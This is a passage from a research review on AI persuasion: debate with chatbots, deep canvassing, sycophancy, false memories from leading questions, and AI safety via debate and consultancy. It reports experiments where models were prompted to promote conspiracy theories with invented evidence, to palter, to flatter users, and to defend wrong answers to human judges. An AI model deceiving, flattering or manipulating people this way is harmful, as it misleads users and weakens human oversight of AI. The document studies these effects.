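The other 58 participants wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view. Among people arguing for their own view, talking with the AI shifted opinions further than writing the essay did (*d* = 0.43). Among people arguing against their own view, the AI had no such advantage, and those who talked with it reported understanding the other side's perspective less well just after the task than the essay writers did (*d* = 0.53). Hearing good arguments for your real opinion seems to make arguing against it less effective.

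These comparisons are rough because only 58 people were divided between two essays. The *p*-value for the shift in opinions was .017, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.78. Listing arguments for their own side may also have made the essay writers more attached to it, which could explain some of the difference. A cleaner experiment would vary the person's side and the AI's side separately.

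Of the people told to argue against their own view, 17.3% didn't argue against the AI, which was saying what they believed. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out people who didn't follow the instructions, so this probably doesn't explain the main result.

Zhu and colleagues had also predicted that a hostile opponent would make people defend their views harder. In the debate version, the AI opened with remarks like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In the discussion version, it asked people to help it see what it was missing and looked for common ground. Among people defending their own side, the gap between their ratings of the two groups fell by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance. Both are before-and-after changes, so they may include some drift, but neither shows the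 predicted entrenchment.

This result is consistent with Crawford and Ruscio's study, in which participants justified their political beliefs with nobody arguing back and came to hold them more strongly. Defending a view may entrench it when people hear only their own side, but not when an AI argues the other side.

The softening was limited, though. Opinions on three issues the AI hadn't discussed did not change, and when people returned two weeks later, the gap in their ratings had widened again. The later ratings were about a new topic, so they don't show whether people had kept their kinder view of opponents on the first.

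People who had argued against their own views may have become readier to take other people's perspectives after the first session. Their scores on a questionnaire measuring this didn't change significantly during either session, but rose by 0.58 points in the two weeks between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest a sleeper effect, in which a message has more influence once people forget whatever made them discount it at first. On this account, people forgot the AI's arguments sooner than the ones they had made themselves for the other side.

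However, they looked for this pattern only after collecting the data. They tested four periods for each of two groups, and eight independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below .05 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. The rise was also larger than among the essay writers, but only ten of them were available for comparison. Over the whole study, neither group's score changed significantly.

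### Deep canvassing, step by step

Deep canvassing is the best-tested way of questioning people without judging them. Campaigners draw out people's views on the doorstep before making their own case, in a conversation that takes about ten minutes. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination.

The canvasser first told the voter that they might have to vote on the law, and asked for their opinion and their reasons. The voter then watched a video with arguments on both sides. Next, the canvasser asked about a time when people had judged the voter negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to see how this was similar to what transgender people go through. At the end, the canvasser asked whether and how the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

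The researchers had recruited voters by post for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys, and randomly assigned them to this conversation or one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them. Afterwards, voters assigned to this conversation rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" than those assigned to the recycling one. For comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect on acceptance of transgender people was still there three months later.

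Support for the law, however, was at first no higher in the treatment group than in the recycling group, after either three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. The treatment group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the difference between them remained.

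*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three further experiments, designed to find out which parts of the conversation mattered. They involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, and tested attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the immigration experiment, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and told a story about an immigrant they knew or their own experience of immigration. They showed interest in whatever the voter said and didn't criticise hostile remarks. They also asked questions that led voters to work out for themselves what the stories implied, which is the most Socratic part of the method. They corrected misconceptions and gave their own arguments only afterwards.

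The table shows effects, in standard deviations, on an overall measure of prejudice and policy views. The figures for everyone reached include people who closed the door early.

| Group discussed | Conversation | Everyone reached | People who took part | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (2016) | Stories and video | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3–6 months |
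| Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people | Stories and video | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people | Video story only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people | Stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

Every effect was statistically significant except that of arguments alone. They are small, but they come from one conversation with a stranger at the door or on the phone. In the immigration experiment, the average share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

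Arguments alone had no detectable effect on views about immigrants, whereas facts worked better than stories against conspiracy theories. This may be because disliking a group of people depends less on any one claim than believing a conspiracy theory does, so a story about someone in that group may have more effect than a statistic.

The conversations with stories also lasted longer, averaging 11 minutes against 5 for arguments alone. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains the result, because longer conversations did no better in the next experiment. In that experiment, some canvassers showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman's story but didn't tell their own stories or ask for the voter's. This worked about as well as the full exchange, although the experiment could have missed a meaningful difference. A story can apparently affect people even if nobody asks about their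 own lives.

### Does being listened to change minds?

Deep canvassing combines telling stories with listening, so its success can't show that listening matters. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and a colleague (2025) tested the two separately, using video conversations of about ten minutes between trained canvassers and 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. They randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment.

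The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and still had an effect five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

Deep canvassing has such small effects that this experiment could have missed a slight benefit. With 1,485 people split into two equal groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, or possibly a smaller one after adjusting for people's earlier answers. Even if listening helps a little, it is unlikely to be the main reason deep canvassing works. That may also help explain why an AI with a deep-canvassing prompt persuaded people less than one told simply to be persuasive.

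Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, found a similar split between how people feel and what they think. In three experiments, participants recalled or imagined a political conversation with someone from the other side. Those who pictured an attentive, non-judgmental listener felt more open towards political opponents, but their political attitudes did not change. They were also slightly more willing to have such conversations in future (*d* = 0.20 across the three experiments), though this effect was inconsistent. The paper cites earlier studies in which good listening did make people's views less extreme, so imagining a good listener may have a weaker effect than having one.

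Motivational interviewing combines a gentle manner with self-persuasion. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it as a form of counselling, originally for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions, avoids arguing, and repeats back the client's own reasons for changing, so that the client ends up making the case for change. This suits people who are unsure about changing, as many heavy drinkers are, but it may do little for someone who has no doubts. The counsellor also chooses which remarks to encourage, and so could in principle use the method to talk someone out of a true belief.

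A gentle manner did make a difference in the part of Zhu and colleagues' experiment where people argued against their own view. A collaborative discussion narrowed the gap between their ratings of the two sides more than a debate did (*d* = 0.26), and they reported more understanding of the other side. But the collaborative AI also looked for common ground, so it probably argued less forcefully for people's real opinions than the debating AI did. Its manner may have helped mainly by changing what the AI said.

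The people defending their own side softened their views about equally in either style, and conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much whether or not researchers told them to expect a debate. None of these conversations was abusive, and users might well leave a chatbot that mocked them. But when people stay and hear the other side's case, a gentler tone seems to make little difference to how much their views change.

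## Can AI dialogue lead people away from the truth?

AI models told to argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it about as much as models told to argue against it can lower that belief. An AI can also mislead people without arguing, by making them doubt things they were right about, asking questions that assume something false, or agreeing with their mistakes.

### When doubt makes people less accurate

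People are often surer than they should be, but whether general doubt makes them more accurate depends on how often they were right in the first place.

One measure of accuracy is the squared-error score. To calculate it, write a person's confidence as a number from 0 to 1, count a true belief as 1 and a false one as 0, and square the difference:

error = (confidence − truth)²

A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. Someone who is 80% sure of a belief has an error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false.

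Suppose people are 80% sure of each of their beliefs, and a chatbot's questions lower their confidence in every one to 70%. Their error rises from 0.04 to 0.09 on each true belief and falls from 0.64 to 0.49 on each false one. If half of their beliefs are true, their average error before the questions is:

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34

| Share of beliefs that are true | Average error at 80% sure | Average error at 70% sure |
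|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Lowering everyone's confidence from 80% to 70% helps people who are right half the time, because they were far too confident, but it makes confidence less accurate for people who are right 80% of the time. Blanket doubt therefore helps only people who were overconfident, and not all of them. In this example, it helps those who are right less than 75% of the time. Someone who is right 78% of the time was 2 points too confident at 80% but is 8 points underconfident at 70%.

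If the questions had lowered confidence only in the false beliefs, the average error of the people who were right 80% of the time would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.13.

In experiments on conspiracy theories, a chatbot that only makes people more doubtful can appear to correct their beliefs, because nearly all of those beliefs are false. If only one in ten is true, lowering people's confidence in every belief from 80% to 70% cuts the average squared error from 0.58 to 0.45. The same chatbot could make people less accurate about ordinary beliefs, since more of those are true. Meyer and colleagues found that thinking about reservations lowered people's ratings of statements about food.

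### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

The AI in *Just the Facts* weakened conspiracy beliefs because its prompt instructed it to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite prompt in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. In every experiment except the third, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence.

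| Experiment | AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4 (1,272 people, four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
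| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear the case for it.

None of the experiments had a control group, but drift can't explain results like these. In the first experiment, the two groups started with similar beliefs and moved about 26 points apart.

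On average, arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage in the first two experiments, but it did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may account for part of that gap, since people started at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise.

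People also had little sense of being misled. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and about as unbiased. This preference may not hold generally, because an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, found that people rated the AI that argued against the theory better overall.

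Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief when it argued for a theory by roughly two-thirds, and hardly changed the fall when it argued against one. One reason for the smaller rise is that the model often couldn't make the case for the theory. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was meant to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief 64% as much as in the second experiment. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so comparing the second and third experiments is less secure than comparing arguments for and against a theory within the third.

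Much of the remaining effect probably came from *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An AI could tell Anna, truthfully, that the Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long and that astronauts have photographed it from orbit. She might then be even more certain that someone on the Moon could see it. Checking each claim would not catch paltering, though it is the obvious remedy for the trade-off Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasion and accuracy.

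After the conversation, everyone whose AI had been told to promote a theory read a warning that it might have used false information. They then talked to GPT-4o again, which this time rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. So the new beliefs were easy to correct, at least within minutes and with an explicit warning. Outside a study, people misled by a chatbot may get no warning, and may repeat the theory for a month before hearing a correction.

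People were also more cautious about spreading a theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory lowered the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. None of the four models significantly raised that share when told to promote the theory.

### Questions that assume something false

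An AI that only asks questions can't invent evidence, but its questions can still contain false assumptions. Suppose a chatbot asks Anna whether astronauts saw the Great Wall on the first Moon landing or only on later ones. By choosing either answer, she accepts that they saw it, and even "I don't know" leaves the assumption in place. Philosophers of language call such an assumption a presupposition. To reject it, Anna would have to challenge the question, which takes more effort than picking an answer.

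Samantha Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested questions like this on 200 people in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. (This is not the Chan who led the meta-analyses of corrections.) Participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test, while the others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

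Some people answered the questions in an online survey, and others answered a chatbot that followed a script. A third group answered a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer, with instructions to agree with people and reinforce what they said. If someone said yes to the camera question, this chatbot told them they were right and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

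| Who asked the questions | False details remembered straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five false details. The paper also describes 36.4% as the share of users who were misled, but it is the average number of false memories (1.82) divided by five.

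The scripted chatbot, which only asked questions, is the closest of these to a question-only AI. People who answered it falsely remembered about two and a half times as many details as the control group did. People who took the survey did not have a significantly different number of false memories from those who used the scripted chatbot, so the wording of the questions seems to have mattered more than the chat format.

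The chatbot that agreed with people produced significantly more false memories than the scripted one (*p* = .04). A week later, people who had talked with it were also more confident in those memories. It both approved of people's answers and elaborated on the false details, so the experiment can't show how much approval alone contributed.

People's confidence in their accurate memories did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questions created specific false memories without causing general doubt. A later experiment with 180 people, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), inserted misinformation into chatbot conversations with participants who had read an article. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, this created false memories and also lowered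 people's confidence in what they remembered correctly. The experiment tested memory only immediately after the conversations, and the article had no personal importance to the participants.

Open-ended questions carry less risk. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and then answer questions from either untrained adults or ChatGPT. A researcher put ChatGPT's questions to the children. The kinds of question that interviewing guidelines recommend, such as "Tell me what happened", drew out more correct information whether they came from an adult or ChatGPT. ChatGPT's questions produced less false information in total, but no less per question, so the difference was apparently due to ChatGPT asking fewer questions.

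### Does an agreeable chatbot entrench beliefs?

*Sycophantic* chatbots flatter users or side with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how such chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o or, as a control, chatted with it about dogs and cats. For the gun control discussions, the researchers told the chatbot to affirm the person's view, told it to question that view and open the person up to other views, or gave it no special instructions. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and health care.

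People's opinions became more extreme and certain after they talked with the affirming chatbots, and less so after they talked with the questioning ones. They preferred the affirming chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. These effects may not be very dependable, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes the same experiments as showing no effect of standard models and only an occasional effect of the specially instructed ones.

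In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts supporting one side, while others only validated the person or disagreed with them. Opinions became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, and people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation.

Agreement may have more influence in a personal dispute, where the chatbot knows little beyond what the user has told it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Compared with people who met disapproval, those who were endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise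 or make amends. The differences were larger in two experiments where people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after disapproval.

No group talked with a neutral AI, so disapproval may have caused some of this difference by making people more willing to reconsider. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In an example from the paper's 2025 preprint, a user gives their view of a situation and asks what to do next. An AI that offers suggestions without questioning that view has implicitly accepted it.

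Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the main evidence against the worry that sycophancy entrenches people's views. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either talked with an AI or decided without one. About 62% of the considerations the standard AI raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after talking with the AI than without it. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the gap to widen.

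When the AI was told to be more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning. People's decisions converged less, but they did not move further apart than in the group without an AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to agree with them and allow for it. Suppose Ben is 70% sure that the car ban would help shops, and knows that a chatbot agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. Its agreement multiplies his odds by only 0.9 / 0.8, which raises his confidence to about 72%. An objection would halve his odds and lower his confidence to about 54%. But if Ben wrongly thinks the chatbot agrees with only 30% of mistaken users, its agreement triples his odds and raises his confidence to about 88%. This fits their finding that less frequent AI users converged less.

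Their decisions involved less personal loyalty than politics or a quarrel with a friend, so the result may not apply to those. But it agrees with the *Financial Times* data editor's view, reported in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), that AIs tend to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion.

An agreeable AI can also mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" will become more confident on learning that 8, 10, 12 also fits, although the rule is simply that the numbers go up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that ordinary chatbots gave people confirming examples, as did chatbots instructed to do so. People who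 got random sequences that fitted the true rule did better, because some of the sequences contradicted their guesses.

### A questioner that accepts every answer

Now suppose a chatbot asks Ben why he supports the car ban, replies "That makes sense", and asks for another reason. It hasn't given him any facts or told him that he is right about the ban. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a question-only AI that accepts every answer or to one that challenges weak answers, to test whether accepting every answer entrenches their views.

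The evidence is mixed on whether an accepting questioner entrenches beliefs. If people take neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, Ben may conclude that his reasons have passed a test. Chan and colleagues' agreeable chatbot also strengthened false memories more than the one that moved on to the next question. But Rathje and colleagues attribute the increase in extremity mostly to one-sided facts, which an AI that only asks questions doesn't provide. An accepting questioner therefore probably entrenches beliefs less than a chatbot that agrees and adds supporting facts. It could still do some harm if it asks only for reasons that support Ben's view, because he would then supply the one-sided facts himself.

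Developers could easily build such a chatbot by accident, because language models tend to validate users. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026), which describes an AI that interviews people about their inner experience, reports that much of the design work went into making it question people and withhold agreement. Chip praised an answer despite its instructions. Making a questioner friendlier may make it more likely to validate users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models would call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might say that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

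### Does questioning respect people more than arguing does?

Someone might prefer questions to arguments, even if questions correct fewer mistakes, because asking questions respects a person's right to make up their own mind. Anna uses her own reasons to reach her own conclusion, and she doesn't have to trust claims she can't check during the conversation. Trusting such claims can be risky, because AIs in the experiments invented evidence for conspiracy theories.

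But whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence over the conclusion. In the earlier example, Ben became more confident when a chatbot asked only for his reasons and less confident when it asked only for his reservations. Every point came from Ben, so he would probably feel that he had made up his own mind both times. When a chatbot argues with him, he knows which conclusion it is pushing and can resist it. Being open about its aim may not make the AI much less persuasive, since warning people that it would try to persuade them made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*.

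Questions are also harder to police than claims. An instruction to make only accurate claims made the AI much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it would not stop a chatbot from asking parents to list their doubts about a vaccine and never asking why they might trust it. Having a chatbot question only false beliefs would avoid spreading general doubt, but its choice of topics would then depend on a judgement about which beliefs are false, and the user would never get to hear or dispute that judgement.

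How much control a person keeps depends on the kind of question. In Sun and colleagues' classification, an open invitation such as "What happened next?" lets the child control the account, while a suggestive question introduces something the child never mentioned. The chatbot's question to Anna about the road fell between the two, because it left her to judge the comparison.

Withholding an answer can also limit autonomy. If a chatbot could tell Anna how small an object the eye can make out from the Moon but keeps asking questions, it decides for her what she gets to consider. For questioning to respect her autonomy more than an argument would, the chatbot has to be open about its aim and give her facts when she asks.

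A chatbot should also treat people on both sides of an issue alike. A developer could check this by having users with opposite beliefs talk to it, then comparing the questions it asks and the summaries it gives. Chip's questions might well pass this test, since they would suit almost any belief.

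## Can AI debate correct a judge who starts out wrong?

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. In the two main experiments that asked human judges for their answers before the debate, more of them were right afterwards. But in the larger set of results, debate corrected wrong judgements no more often than a single AI did, and its advantage was that it changed fewer right judgements to wrong ones.

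### Why set two AIs against each other?

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers. This stops working when people can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs on the results of debates instead. Two AIs each state an answer and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks the AI that gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the original proposal the AIs choose their own answers and may agree, but in most experiments researchers make one AI defend a wrong answer.

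Suppose Anna has to judge a debate about the Great Wall. One AI says that an astronaut on the Moon could see it because it is thousands of kilometres long. Its opponent replies that the wall is only a few metres wide, and that the eye can't separate details less than about a sixtieth of a degree apart. At the distance of the Moon, that is about 110 kilometres:

384,000 km × tan(1/60°) ≈ 112 km

Anna would not have thought of this argument, but she can look up both numbers and do the multiplication. The AIs could have argued about sunlight or haze instead. Irving and colleagues think the judge doesn't need to hear every possible argument, because an AI with a better one would have used it. So one exchange between strong debaters is evidence of how the others would have gone, just as one game between Go professionals is evidence of which opening move was better.

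In theory, a limited judge could settle very large questions this way. Suppose an AI gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. It must then say how many are in each half of that range. The two figures have to add up to its total, so at least one is false, and its opponent points out which. The AI splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add a few figures and check that number. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

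Outside mathematics, the method depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper tests this claim on a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

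A human judge, unlike that program, may already have an opinion. The honest AI's argument may depend on a premise that both AIs accept but Anna doesn't. She might feel sure her eyes are much sharper than that and decide the honest AI is wrong. Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. This bias is closely related to biased assimilation, which Lord and colleagues studied with evidence on the death penalty.

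Even a judge who weighs every point fairly may start too far from the truth. Suppose that in each round the true side's point is worth 0.5 in log-odds and the false side's is worth 0.3. An undecided judge will favour the truth after one round. But if Anna starts 80% sure of the false answer, she will still be about 69% sure of it after three rounds:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.79

The judge would need seven rounds to change her verdict. Until then, she would keep ruling for the dishonest debater, even though the honest one made the stronger case in every round.

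If most judges share a false belief, AIs trained to win debates would learn to argue for it, whereas judges' random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many debates. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that debate may therefore amplify whatever abilities a judge has. Judges who give up a bias once someone reveals it would become more accurate, while judges who welcome support for their biases would become less accurate. A threshold of ability might separate the two groups, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition.

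### Questioning one AI instead

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the second AI adds. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge doesn't know when. This imitates the worst case, in which an AI has learned to sound right even when it is wrong.

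In consultancy, the judge questions an AI that has to defend a claim, which reverses the roles in AI-led Socratic dialogue. But the judge lacks two advantages that Socrates had. Socrates's partners had to say what they really believed, while a dishonest consultant can say whatever keeps its story consistent. Socrates also knew enough geometry to draw the diagonal, but a judge who doesn't know the answer may not know what to ask. If a consultant told Anna that the wall's length makes it visible, she would have to think to ask about its width.

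In a study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants, many of them university debaters, answered a judge's questions about a story that only the consultants had read. Consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

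Judges' questions don't seem to add much to a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished debate. This surprised the researchers, since judges could have asked about whatever left them unsure.

A judge might do better by asking only for things they can check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that the person should ignore how convincing the AI sounds and count only small checks that they carry out themselves. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, when in fact a tenth of its entries clash. An organiser who checks entries at random has a 10% chance of finding a clash each time, so the chance of missing them all in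 29 checks is under 5%:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

But organisers make mistakes too. If this one wrongly sees a clash in 1% of checks, and rejects the schedule at the first clash, a perfect schedule will pass all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out when some number of checks can keep both kinds of error acceptably low. They have simulated the questioning only with one AI checking another. The answers that passed were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. The method also works only for claims that can be broken into checkable parts, and many political opinions can't be.

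### Judges with no opinion to correct

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 experiments, short debates did not help judges answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote passages from a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no such advantage (78% after debate and 80% after consultancy). In 2024, Khan and colleagues used more persuasive AI debaters on similar stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

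These judges hadn't read the stories they were asked about, so they had little reason to favor either answer at the start. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of each answer. The experiments showed that debate can inform an undecided judge, but they didn't show whether it can correct a judge who starts out wrong.

### COVID-19 and judges who had made up their minds

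*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people did have opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged the claim again. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles; one was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In both formats, the AIs had relevant sources to cite and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each format.

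| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were right 15.2 percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the 4.7-point gap between the formats could easily be due to chance (*p* = .2). A chart caption in the paper describes this gap as significant, but the p-value in the text is far more plausible given only about 220 sessions in each group.

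At the start, the sceptics were wrong about individual claims only slightly more often than the mainstream judges were. A person can accept the scientific consensus on masks and still be wrong about cloth masks. To see whether debate corrects a judge who starts out wrong, it is therefore more useful to follow individual judgements than to compare the two groups. The percentages Rahman and colleagues report imply the following counts for both groups combined.

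| First judgement | Outcome | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Changed to right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right | Changed to wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of mistakes. The difference was that consultancy led judges away from the truth twice as often.

When a judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it 75% of the time. That is a higher rate than in debate, and it fits the evidence that facts from a single AI can change minds. But when a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge switched 51% of the time. Adding a second AI makes it harder to correct a mistaken judge but also harder to mislead a correct one, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if nobody knows which AI is honest.

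Sceptics may have done better with consultants because they were harder to mislead. When judges started out right and a consultant argued for the wrong answer, sceptics changed 39% of their verdicts and mainstream judges changed 61%. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts also doubt an AI that contradicts them, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Mistaken judges were harder to correct when they were confident. After a debate, judges changed 62% of the wrong judgements they had held with less than 40% confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with at least 70% confidence. After consultancy, they changed 42% of these high-confidence wrong judgements, although the difference from debate could be due to chance.

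Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would produce an error of 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

Most judges in the experiment assessed several claims, so their sessions were not independent, and they could learn what to expect from the AIs. The experiment also had no group that judged the claims twice without help. The comparison between debate and consultancy is therefore better supported than the claim that debate was better than no help.

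### One debate per person

In an October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues gave each of 507 human judges only one session. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their subject. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

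Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = .028). It did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

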